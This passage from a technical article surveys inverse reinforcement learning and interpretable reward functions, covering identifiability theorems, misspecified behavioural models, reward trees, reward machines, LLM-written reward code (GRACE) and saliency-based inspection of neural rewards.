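Subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to compare them. The presence and arrival rewards differ by up to 10 on a single step but produce the same behaviour. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for ending in B differ by only 0.002 but lead to opposite policies.

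Skalse and Abate instead use a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison). The calculation has three steps.

1. Remove the effects of shaping and redistribution. One way is to fix any policy, compute its value V in each state, and replace R(s, a, s′) with the expected value of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′), where S′ is the random next state.
2. Divide the result by its size, so that multiplying a reward by a positive number makes no difference.
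3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards. In the version that Skalse and Abate use most, this is half the ordinary straight-line distance, so it runs from 0 to 1.

For the two-state agent, suppose the fixed policy is a coin toss. Its value is 5 in both states under the presence reward, and 5 in A and −5 in B under the arrival reward. Step 1 then turns both rewards into the same function, which gives +0.5 for a step that ends in B and −0.5 for a step that ends in A, so the distance between them is zero.

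A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies alike, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also prove that the distance puts an upper and a lower limit on the worst loss that can result from pursuing one reward instead of the other. These guarantees hold only for the environment and discount factor used to calculate the distance.

### When the environment changes

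Suppose someone takes a reward shaped with a discount factor of 0.9 and uses it for an agent with a different discount factor, γ′. The shaping terms no longer cancel, and the agent behaves as if each step that ends in B earned

1 + (0.9 − γ′) Φ(B)

With Φ(B) = 10 and γ′ = 0.5, this comes to 5, so the agent still prefers B but makes far fewer mistakes. With Φ(B) = 20 and γ′ = 0.99, it comes to −0.8, so the best policy is to settle in A. Shaping can therefore affect behaviour when the discount factor changes.

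Redistribution matters when the transition probabilities change. If the railway makes the connection perfectly reliable, the ordinary commuter gets −30 from changing trains and −40 from the direct train, and still changes trains. The commuter who prefers missed connections gets −41 from changing and switches to the direct train. Skalse and Abate give a similar example with a robot on a grid, where two rewards that are equivalent while the floor is slippery become exact opposites once it is dry.

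They prove that this problem is general. For any agent behaviour and any change in discount factor or transition probabilities, however small, some pairs of rewards that fit the behaviour are at the maximum distance of 1 in the new setting. For the discount factor, this requires that the agent's actions have some effect on what happens next. The result weakens the claim that rewards transfer better than policies, because the reward that transfers is the true one, and behaviour in one environment isn't enough to identify it.

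However, the theorem rules out a guarantee only by considering the worst case, and it doesn't estimate the typical error. To reverse the two-state agent's preference when the discount factor goes from 0.9 to 0.91, Φ(B) has to exceed 100, while the true reward is only 1. A method that favours small or simple rewards is unlikely to return such a function.

An analyst can also restrict the form of the reward. Skalse and Abate point out that redistribution alone cannot turn one reward into a different one if both depend only on the state and the action, and that shaping cannot do so if each rewards only a single transition. But a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. The commuter's travel time depends on whether the connection holds, so a reward that ignores the outcome would be wrong.

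The choice of environment matters even with unlimited data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds that have the same reward features in different layouts. A reward taught in one works in both, but teaching in the other leaves enough ambiguity that the learned reward fails when transferred.

### When the behavioural model is wrong

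The discussion so far assumes that the analyst knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. With people, the assumed behavioural model is always wrong to some degree, which is called misspecification. Skalse and Abate ask when an inference is sound despite this. Their main condition is that any reward the analyst could infer from the agent's actual behaviour must be equivalent to the true reward. They also require that the assumed model can account for whatever behaviour the agent produces, and that the inference would be sound if the model were correct.

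"Equivalent" can mean that the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly or, less strictly, that it has the right optimal policies. The errors each model tolerates depend on which meaning is required.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated when the whole ranking must be right | Errors tolerated when only the optimal policies must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong value of β | Any agent that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
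| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong value of α | A wider class with no simple description |

The right-hand entry for Boltzmann rationality is encouraging because it means an analyst can be quite wrong about the pattern of an agent's mistakes and still identify what the agent considers best, provided the agent takes the best action more often than any other. People with systematic biases may not meet this condition, for example if they usually choose the worse of two options.

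None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose a patient chooses a benefit worth 10 now over one worth 12 a step later. With a discount factor of 0.8 this is the right choice, since 0.8 × 12 is only 9.6. An analyst who assumes 0.9 must conclude that the later benefit is worth less than 11.1 to this patient, and so mistakes impatience for a weaker preference. Across a whole decision process, such errors can combine with the freedom to shape the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. They call this surprising, because researchers often choose discount factors somewhat arbitrarily and may find it hard to establish which one an agent used.

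Small errors in the observed policy can mislead too. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 chooses B 50.025% of the time if the reward for ending in B is 0.001, and 49.975% of the time if it is −0.001. With any realistic sample, an analyst could confuse the two, although the rewards are opposites. Skalse and Abate show that requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because shaping can make a reward larger without affecting the agent's choices. In a case this simple, however, the analyst can see that the agent is choosing almost at random and decline to infer a preference.

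These theorems don't show how wrong IRL usually is about people. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced the errors. So improving the model is worthwhile even without a guarantee. For instance, psychologists have evidence that people discount hyperbolically, meaning that a short delay matters more to them when it is close than when it is far off. All three standard models leave this out.

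### Goals or irrationality?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that we cannot learn a person's reward and behavioural model together by choosing the simplest combination that fits the person's behaviour. They describe a person as a reward paired with a *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases, but an observer sees only the policy.

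Without any restriction on the planner, every reward fits every policy, because some planner returns the observed policy whatever reward it receives. Consider again an agent that goes to B and stays there. At least four accounts fit:

- The agent plans well and wants to be in B.
- The agent plans as badly as possible and wants to be in A.
- The agent wants nothing and simply follows the rule "go to B and stay".
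- The agent thinks only about the present step and gets a reward for doing whatever the rule prescribes.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't justify rejecting all but the first account, although most people would do so at once. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Given any pair that fits, a few more lines of code can apply the planner to the reward to produce the policy, and another few can build the third or fourth account from that policy. These degenerate accounts are therefore never much more complex than the simplest account that fits. The second account is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the sign of the reward and makes the planner reverse it back.

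The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. It shows that degenerate accounts are among the simplest, but not that the reasonable account is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and argue for this informally. A realistic account of a person has to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. The conjecture is plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even if the reasonable account were among the simplest, simplicity would not separate it from its mirror image.

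More observation doesn't help either, because an agent that wants A and plans as badly as possible behaves exactly like one that wants B and plans well, in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which behaviour alone cannot supply. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A modest one is that people don't reliably choose the worst option, which would rule out the explanation that the agent wants A and plans badly. It is harder to find assumptions that are strong enough to identify a reward and still true of the person.

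### Several experts or several environments

If the behavioural model is right, more environments can remove the ambiguity that comes from shaping. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study maximum-entropy experts who have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. One expert's policy π fits the reward

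r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s)

for any choice of the function v, where α is again the weight on randomness. The analyst is free to choose one number for each state, which is the freedom of potential shaping. A second expert with the same reward gives another equation of this kind. Setting the two expressions equal produces a system of linear equations in the two unknown functions, with 2|S| unknowns for |S| states. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so one degree of freedom always remains. Everything else is determined if and only if the matrix of the system has rank 2|S| − 1, which a computer can check.

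The two-state agent passes this check. With a discount factor of 0.9, it takes the better action 73% of the time under either the presence reward or the arrival reward. A second expert with a discount factor of 0.5 still takes it 73% of the time under the presence reward, but more than 99% of the time under the arrival reward. Watching the second expert therefore shows whether the experts like being in B or arriving there. If both experts were perfectly optimal, their behaviour wouldn't distinguish the two rewards, because they would go to B and stay there under either one.

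Rolland and colleagues confirmed the condition in 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, where the rank was always the required 35. They also recovered the reward in a grid of 100 cells from two experts whose moves went wrong at different rates. But no number of experts is enough when the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather. If an agent gets a bonus of 5 on windy days, the bonus adds the same amount to all of its options, so its choices don't reveal the bonus.

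Predictions can still be correct when the reward cannot be identified. In a windy grid world with 400 states, the researchers could not identify the reward, but any reward that fitted four experts acting under different winds also gave the optimal policy under new winds. They prove a separate rank condition for this weaker goal. It also held in a standard model of how a firm invests, where two firms faced random shocks of different sizes and the third environment had much larger shocks.

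In the investment model, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify an unrestricted reward. When the researchers required the reward to be a weighted sum of three known features, they could determine the weights exactly: +1 for output, +1 for existing capital after depreciation and −1 for investment. Short lists of features therefore make a reward easier to identify and to read. But the list must be right, and the wrong signs in the linear model of blood pressure treatment show what can happen when the form of the reward is wrong.

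Real experts who meet these conditions are hard to find. The analyst has to know each expert's discount factor and transition probabilities, although Rolland and colleagues provide a test for estimated probabilities that allows for a bounded error. The experts must also share a reward, which an audit can't assume when it is checking whether doctors at two hospitals have different priorities. A better source might be a single group of doctors before and after a new drug arrives, if their priorities stay the same while their options change.

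### Assuming that the expert is competent

An analyst can also state a normative assumption explicitly and work out its consequences. Benac and colleagues assume that clinicians make near-optimal decisions, and ask how much unrecorded information would have to exist for that to be true. In their example of the unrecorded blood pressure reading, doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low pressure and treatment B to everyone else. Ordinary IRL would conclude that B is better and that doctors get a quarter of cases wrong, but the data are equally consistent with doctors being right every time.

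The method first fits an ordinary reward to all the recorded decisions. It then freezes that reward and gives each patient a personal adjustment to it, which can favour or penalise particular treatments in particular regions of the recorded data. A penalty keeps the adjustments small and few. Their average size indicates how much information may be missing, but the method doesn't recover that information.

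In simulations where the researchers knew what was hidden from the analyst, the measure was larger when more information was hidden. Agents in a navigation task went left or right depending on a hidden fact. Ordinary IRL correctly predicted 68% of the choices in the region where this fact mattered, and the adjusted model predicted nearly all of them. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact controlled one choice, 1.1 when one fact controlled two choices, and 2.7 when two separate facts controlled two choices. In a simulator of brain tumour treatment, the adjustment rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

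They then studied treatment for low blood pressure in intensive care. When the model was given only the time, the average adjustment was 13.66. Adding variables with little bearing on treatment barely changed the average (13.56), but using all 14 clinical variables reduced it to 5.63. With all 14 variables, the adjustments raised agreement with the clinicians' actions from 63% under the ordinary reward to 89%. This increase is weak evidence that the explanation is right, because the method fits each patient's adjustment to the same decisions it then explains.

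The remaining 5.63 could reflect unrecorded bedside observations, but it could just as easily reflect mistakes or doctors with different priorities. The method can't distinguish these because it assumes all doctors share one underlying reward and treats every departure from it as missing information. A large value is best used as a warning that either the records or the assumption of competence is badly wrong. In both cases, the ordinary reward should be interpreted cautiously.

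Gaps in time are easier to handle than unrecorded variables. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) considers records such as GPS traces that drop out for part of a journey. The analyst knows which variables the missing entries would have contained, so the method can compute the probability of the recorded part directly by solving systems of linear equations.

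### Distributions and families of rewards

Bayesian IRL, which returns a probability distribution over rewards, avoids presenting one arbitrary choice as the answer. It is also the approach behind some recent audits of language models. But a distribution cannot add information that the behaviour lacks. If two rewards make the data equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

P(R₁ | data) / P(R₂ | data) = P(R₁) / P(R₂)

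An analyst who initially thinks the presence reward is twice as likely as the arrival reward will still think so after a million observations at a discount factor of 0.9. If the analyst publishes the prior alongside the final distribution, readers can distinguish what the analyst learned from the data and what they assumed. According to Skalse and Abate, the result is probably right if the true reward probably belongs to some restricted set, the method always picks from that set, and inference within the set is sound.

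Another reply is that a unique reward is unnecessary. Skalse and Abate note that many applications tolerate ambiguity because every reward that fits leads to the same result. By the same reasoning, the family of equivalent rewards could serve as the explanation. For the two-state agent, the action leading to B is better by exactly 1 under every reward in the family when the discount factor is 0.9. That is a definite claim about the agent, and it is enough to compare policies in the same environment or to tell an aggressive doctor from a cautious one facing the same patients.

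A family of rewards that all explain the behaviour can't show whether the agent likes being in B or arriving there. This matters in practice because a less patient agent would behave differently under the two rewards, and it is the kind of question people hope a reward will answer. The family also depends on the behavioural model used to derive it. If the analyst allows any planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann do, the family contains every reward function and its members have nothing in common.

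## What forms of reward function can a person read?

A short list of weights is the easiest reward to read, but as the body temperature example showed, a single weight can't express a preference for the middle of a range. Weights also can't account for history unless the features include it. For example, they can't reward a robot for reaching the office only if it has already collected the coffee, unless "has coffee" is one of the features.

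Decision trees, state machines and programs can all express more than a list of weights can, but they are longer, so a reader has more to check.

### Trees fitted to comparisons

A reward tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the altitude below 50?". Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which holds a single number, the reward for every step of behaviour that reaches it. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, fitted such trees to people's choices between pairs of short videos of an agent. As in RLHF, the reward therefore describes what those people prefer.

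Finding the best tree in a single optimisation is computationally intractable, so the method works in four stages.

1. Estimate returns. Give every recorded trajectory one score, so that the trajectories people preferred score higher. Later versions use the Bradley-Terry model for this.
2. Set the leaf rewards. Divide each trajectory's score evenly among its steps. A leaf's reward is the average over all the steps that reach it.
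3. Grow the tree. Try every possible new test at every leaf, add the one that improves the fit most, and repeat until the tree reaches a size limit or no test helps.
4. Prune it. Remove tests one at a time until only the root is left, then keep the version with the best balance between fit and number of leaves.

Suppose three simulated flights of 20 steps each have estimated returns of −10, −20 and −60, or −0.5, −1 and −3 per step. One leaf covers every step below an altitude of 50, with one step from the second flight and nine from the third. Its reward is (1 × −1 + 9 × −3) / 10 = −2.8. The leaf for all other steps has a reward of −1.24.

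With an even split, every step of a bad flight counts as bad, including the 11 steps that the third flight spent at a safe altitude. Such errors average out if the recorded flights are varied enough. Otherwise, the tree may reward something that accompanies success without causing it.

This happened in one of Bewley and Lecue's experiments, where 62 people compared videos of a car driving to a goal at a random position. The main rules of the resulting tree were:

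| Test, in the order the tree applies them | Reward |
|---|---|
| Distance to the goal is below 1.16 | Highest |
| Distance to the goal is below 5.84 | Positive but smaller |
| Vertical position is outside −1.64 to 1.68 | Negative |
| Car is facing away from the goal | Moderately positive |

The first two rules make sense. The other two reward a car for staying in a narrow corridor with its back to the goal, which presumably none of the 62 people wanted. The car always started at vertical position 0, facing right, so it reached the goal most easily when the goal was straight ahead, and most of the successful recordings showed it driving forward. Some agents trained on this reward reached the goal, but others stayed in the corridor. Anyone who reads the tree can find the mistake and see how to fix it, for example by collecting more varied recordings. But the researchers already knew the agents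 had failed when they looked for the mistake, so the case doesn't show that a reader would have caught it in advance.

Bewley and Lecue ran tests on four small tasks, using about 600 comparisons for each, which would take a person roughly an hour. When a program made the comparisons using a known reward, the agents matched ordinary reinforcement learning on two tasks and fell slightly short on the others. When the 62 people made the comparisons, the agents did nearly as well on two tasks but failed on the car and a maze.

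In another experiment, one person gave feedback in the form of comparisons while a simulated lunar lander was still learning. The first tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the lander crashed. When the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the new tree penalised descending faster than 0.55, and the lander touched down softly. The difference between the landers is easy to see in the two trees.

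### Trees and neural networks in a flight simulator

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, improved the third stage. Their method chooses the test that leaves the fewest wrongly predicted comparisons, whereas the original chose tests that made the scores within each leaf as similar as possible. They compared both kinds of tree with neural network rewards on three tasks for a simulated fast jet: following another jet in a straight line, chasing one that turns at random, and approaching a runway. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present the same experiments for an aviation audience and give the reward formulas in full.

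No pilots took part. A program made 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights for each task, using a formula that the learning methods could not see. For the chase, the formula was

R = −( |distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × |roll| + 100 × [altitude < 50] )

The last term is 100 when the jet is below 50 and zero otherwise. This formula uses four of the 30 features available to the learning methods.

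The table below gives the median loss in performance over 10 runs. A value of 0 means the agent did as well as one using the true formula, and 1 means it did no better than one acting at random.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, new method | Tree, original method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The new trees had about 20 leaves and lost between 4% and 12% of the available performance. The loss was largest on the simplest task, where the true reward is a weighted sum. This is expected, because a tree can only approximate a straight slope with a series of steps. Bewley and colleagues suspect that trees do relatively better as the true reward becomes less linear, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

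Because the true formula is known, the tree can also be checked as an explanation. The best tree for the chase has 17 leaves. It uses all four features in the formula and has the altitude threshold of 50, and agents using it went below that altitude in only 8 of 500 flights. But it misses the ideal distance of 20. Its lowest distance threshold is 43.3, so flying 40 away rather than 20 makes no difference to the reward. It also tests features that aren't in the formula, such as closing speed. Agents using it nevertheless did slightly better than agents using the true formula.

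Another advantage of trees is that a reader can trace each number back to the data. The leaf for low altitude contains 30 steps from four flights. In 49 comparisons, one flight had visited this leaf and the other had visited the neighbouring leaf for safe altitudes, and the judge preferred the second flight every time. Someone who doubts the rule can look at those comparisons. The same kind of check shows that another leaf's reward comes from only one step of one good flight, when the jet was more than 73 away from its target.

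The trees performed well until the simulated judge got about 20% of comparisons wrong. Real pilots may be harder to learn from, since they may disagree with each other or judge by something outside the 30 features. Bewley and colleagues leave testing with real pilots to future work.

### Rewards that depend on history

A tree that uses only one step at a time can't represent a task with several stages. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a form of reward that can. A reward machine has a fixed number of internal states and runs alongside the agent. After every step, it receives a list of the events that just happened, moves to its next state and outputs a reward. In the paper's example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations.

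| Machine's state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

Entering the office earns 1 if the machine is in the "has coffee" state and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore depends on what the robot did earlier as well as where it is now. If we count the machine's state as part of the robot's situation, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again.

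A reader of this table learns the order of the subgoals and what ends the task. Reward machines can also contain branches and loops. But a machine with a fixed number of states can't keep an unlimited count, so it can't give a reward that depends on how many times the robot has visited a room. It also can't represent noisy rewards, because each transition gives a fixed number. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) instead has each transition give a probability distribution over rewards.

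Toro Icarte and colleagues designed reward machines for engineers who already know the reward and want an agent to learn faster. To use one as an explanation, an analyst has to recover it from data. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws on reward machines for this purpose. The main obstacle is that somebody has to list the events, such as "coffee" and "decoration", and write a function that detects them in raw observations. The machine can't refer to anything missing from that list.

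Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove the need for such a list. Their machines use conditions on the raw state, such as "x is at least 2 and below 3". In one task, a robot has to visit the left office, then the right office, then return to its starting point, earning rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for the three stops. The algorithm isn't given these rewards in advance. It starts with a one-state machine, trains an agent, and compares the rewards the machine predicts with those the agent receives. When they differ, it saves the whole trajectory as a counterexample. A constraint solver then searches for a machine that reproduces the rewards in every saved trajectory, trying one state, then two, and so on, and filling in the numbers in the conditions. The resulting agents did as well as those using earlier reward machines and better than standard methods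 without one.

This saves the engineer some work but leaves the reader to figure out that a certain rectangle of coordinates is the left office. The algorithm also requires recorded rewards, so it can't be used on a doctor or a bee. It suits an analyst who can run a control system and record its reward signal but doesn't have the code that produces the signal.

### Programs with gaps

In Zhou and Li's *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021), an engineer writes the reward as a program but leaves the numbers blank, and the method fills them in using demonstrations. One of the tasks is a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The program gives separate unknown rewards for reaching the goal, unlocking the door and picking up the key. There is no penalty for dropping the key if the door has already been unlocked, and an unknown penalty if it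 hasn't.

The values that fill the blanks must be chosen carefully. If picking up the key gave a reward of 0.5 and dropping it gave a penalty of only 0.2, an agent could gain 0.3 by picking it up and dropping it, and could repeat this forever. The engineer therefore adds constraints, for example that no event may give more reward than reaching the goal.

To fill in the blanks, the method keeps a probability distribution over their values and trains an agent on the most likely program. A neural network learns to distinguish the agent's trajectories from the expert's. The method then shifts the distribution towards programs whose high-reward trajectories the network misclassifies as the expert's, and repeats.

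Agents given 10 demonstrations learned the key-and-door task faster than agents trained on the environment's own reward, which comes only at the goal. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a standard method that uses a neural network as the reward, scored close to zero. A single demonstration worked about as well as 10. The completed program also worked on a grid with four times the area. In the hardest maze, six demonstrations were enough, but performance dropped sharply with fewer.

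Zhou and Li also tried random numbers that satisfied the constraints. On the larger key-and-door grid, these worked better than the environment's own reward, but not as well as the learned numbers. In a second task, with several rooms, the random numbers worked worse than the environment's own reward. So the demonstrations helped, but on the simpler task much of the benefit came from what the engineer had written.

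The program can therefore show how much weight the demonstrations support for each event, but it can't reveal a goal that the engineer didn't think of. The weights can also be interpreted in more than one way. An expert who cares only about reaching the goal will pick up the key and unlock the door on the way, so a positive reward for unlocking the door doesn't mean that the expert values unlocking it for its own sake.

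### Code written by a language model

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the whole program. Earlier systems of this kind relied on a description of the task or on the true reward to judge the code. GRACE, developed at Apple, needs only demonstrations and examples of other behaviour, which at first come from an agent acting at random. It works in a loop:

1. The language model reads some of the expert's trajectories and writes a first set of reward functions in Python.
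2. The system scores each function by how well it separates expert states from the others.
3. It selects functions to revise, favouring those with high scores. The language model receives the code of each one, along with states that it scored badly and the values it gave them, and writes a corrected version. The system keeps the best functions and repeats this step many times.
4. It trains an agent on the best function for a limited time and adds the agent's trajectories to the non-expert examples. Then it returns to step 2.

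The third step is an evolutionary search, with the language model supplying the mutations. The score of a reward function r is

f(r) = E_expert[ log D(s) ] + E_other[ log(1 − D(s)) ],  where D(s) = exp(r(s)) / ( exp(r(s)) + π(a | s) )

D(s) is the estimated probability that a state came from the expert, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy assigns to the recorded action. If π(a | s) is 0.5, a reward of 3 gives D = 0.98 and a reward of −3 gives D = 0.09. A reward function scores well if it gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to other states.

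Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions such as "go to the red ball". On all 20 levels, the final code ranked every expert state above every other state, including in trajectories it had not been fitted to. The table shows how often agents trained on each reward succeeded on some of the levels. GRACE used 8 demonstrations per level, while GAIL used 2,000.

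| Level | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open the door at a location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door matching the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort objects by colour (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on every level. It sometimes beat the true reward because that reward comes only on success, while the generated code can reward partial progress. GRACE's code read the grid as a table of object types and colours, whereas GAIL's network worked from images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using code instead of a neural network.

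The researchers designed the last three levels themselves, in case the language model had seen the public ones in its training data. Results on these levels are much weaker. Agents trained on the true reward also failed at two of them, so we can learn little about the code from those two. On the remaining level, agents did much worse with GRACE than with the true reward.

The second set of tests used simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. GAIL and AIRL, a related neural method, each learned from 200 demonstrations. The scores are average returns under the true reward.

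| Robot | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE did best among the learned rewards on Hopper and Ant. Its Walker scores varied by about 600 between runs, so little can be concluded from the differences there. GRACE did clearly worse on Humanoid, whose state is a long array of numbers that the language model may have had trouble reasoning about. GRACE made about 2,000 calls to the language model for each robot.

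The third test used the clock app on an Android phone, with 8 to 12 demonstrations per task. Here too the code perfectly separated expert states from the others, and it was good enough to train agents to use the app. The reward for setting a timer is about 220 lines long. It gives 0.2 for having the timer tab open, up to 0.7 for the correct digits typed so far, and 100 when the digits match the request. It gives the full 100 even if the timer isn't running. A reader can notice this in the code and decide whether it is what the user wanted. It would be much harder to notice in the weights of a neural network.

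### A goal or a mark of expertise?

GRACE's score measures how well a function separates expert states from other states, so a function can score well without capturing the expert's goal. For example, good drivers check their mirrors often, so a function that counts mirror checks might separate them from bad drivers very well. But it wouldn't indicate where any driver was trying to go, and an agent trained on it would learn to check the mirrors constantly.

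The choice of examples matters a great deal here. A BabyAI level ends when the agent succeeds, so Sapora and colleagues counted only the last state of each demonstration as an expert state. Code that picks out those states has to describe success, or at least something that always accompanies it. In the clock app, the language model could likewise discard states that didn't matter for the task. The robots have no final moment of success, so the code has to describe what expert movement looks like in general. Here are three lines from the reward it wrote for the Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward:

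| Line of code | What it adds to the reward | Comment beside the line |
|---|---|---|
| `reward += jnp.minimum(0.0, state[0]) * 2.0` | Twice feature 0 if that is negative, otherwise nothing | "Bonus for negative feature 0" |
| `reward -= jnp.maximum(0.0, state[0]) * 2.0` | Minus twice feature 0 if that is positive, otherwise nothing | "Penalty for positive feature 0" |
| `reward += jnp.maximum(0.0, state[5]) * 3.0` | Three times feature 5 if that is positive, otherwise nothing | "Bonus for positive feature 5" |

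The comments in the full program explain these choices by noting which values are typical of the expert and which of the learner. The features have numbers instead of names, so a reader needs the simulator's documentation to interpret them. If feature 5 is forward speed, the third line states the robot's task. Most of the other lines penalise large feature values because the learner tended to have them.

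The first comment is also wrong. If feature 0 is −1, the first line adds −1 × 2 = −2, which is a penalty. A later line subtracts another 0.5, so a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 in total, while a value of +1 lowers it by only 2. The code does the opposite of what its comments describe. Agents trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards still came within 5% of the score achieved with the true reward, so the error was not apparent from their scores. A reader could find it with a little arithmetic, but one who skimmed the comments would get the wrong explanation.

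Step 4 of the loop offers some protection against rewarding behavior that is only a sign of expertise. An agent trained to stare at the mirrors would soon crash, and its trajectories would join the non-expert examples, so counting mirror checks would no longer separate expert from non-expert examples. But the researchers used this step only for the robots, repeating it 10 times. They considered it unnecessary for BabyAI and the clock app because the code already separated the examples perfectly.

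Even code that separated the examples perfectly could be a poor reward. On the level where the agent has to open the door that matches the key, agents trained on such code succeeded only 35% of the time. The code may have had the wrong goal or given too little guidance toward the right one. Sapora and colleagues describe clear cases of a wrong goal on other levels. For a task that required opening two doors in a certain order, GRACE often generated rewards that ignored the order. For a task that required sorting objects into rooms, it sometimes rewarded picking up each object and dropping it anywhere. They say that adding a relevant counterexample easily fixes such errors, but someone first has to notice the error or train an agent that exposes it.

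Some lines of the code are there to help the agent learn, not to describe the goal. When a correct reward left the agent stuck, the researchers asked the language model to add intermediate rewards. This made training faster and more successful, but it also makes the code harder to interpret, because a reader can't always tell which lines describe what the expert wanted and which are hints for the learner. The 0.2 reward for opening the timer tab is surely a hint, but a penalty on "feature 7" could be either.

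Code also has practical limits, and works best when the state already consists of meaningful quantities. Sapora and colleagues give the example of "navigate to the cat", which is hard to program from raw pixels. They suggest letting the code call a trained image classifier. The reward would then be readable except for the part that recognises cats.

They call their rewards interpretable because they are Python code, but they report no test of whether people understand them. Bewley and Lecue's 62 volunteers watched videos and gave preferences, but the researchers interpreted the trees themselves. Such tests are possible. Bewley and colleagues cite one comparison of ways to explain rewards, by Sanneman and Shah (2022), that used measures designed around people. A simple test would give people a reward function and two situations and ask which earns more. The Hopper code would be a hard case,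 because anyone who trusted its comments would expect −1 to earn more than +1 on feature 0.

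## How can a neural reward function be inspected after training?

Often a reward function is already a neural network, and an engineer wants to know what it rewards before relying on it. If the engineer trains an agent on it and the agent behaves badly, the engineer can't tell whether the reward was wrong or the training failed. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) therefore examined the reward itself in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They also expect rewards to be easier to understand than the policies of capable agents. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can know that the driver is going to the airport without being able to predict the turns.

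In 2019, Russell and Santos fitted a decision tree to the reward function and read the tree. Michaud and colleagues later examined the network directly instead, because a simplified copy may leave out the fault an engineer is looking for.

### Which inputs affect the reward?

A neural reward function can be inspected with two kinds of map. A gradient saliency map shows, for one step of behaviour, how fast the reward changes as each pixel changes slightly. An occlusion map suits larger images, where a single pixel has little effect on the reward. It shows how much the reward changes when each patch of the image is blurred in turn.

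Both maps only suggest what the network might be doing. To test a guess, the researchers built an input by hand and checked what reward the network gave it. (*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead breaks down the internal activity of a language model's reward.)

The networks were trained on the true reward along an expert's trajectories, which is easier than learning from people. In one task, an agent on an 11 by 11 grid earns 1 for covering a goal block, which starts in one of two corners. The true reward depends on where the block was before the step and whether the agent covers it afterwards. The saliency maps showed that the network used almost no information from before the step. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network output 1 whenever the goal block was missing from the grid, since the agent hides the block by standing on it, and they confirmed this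 with handmade inputs.

| Handmade input | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | Strongly negative |

If the grid contained an object that deleted all goal blocks, an agent trained on this reward would head for it and earn nothing under the true reward.

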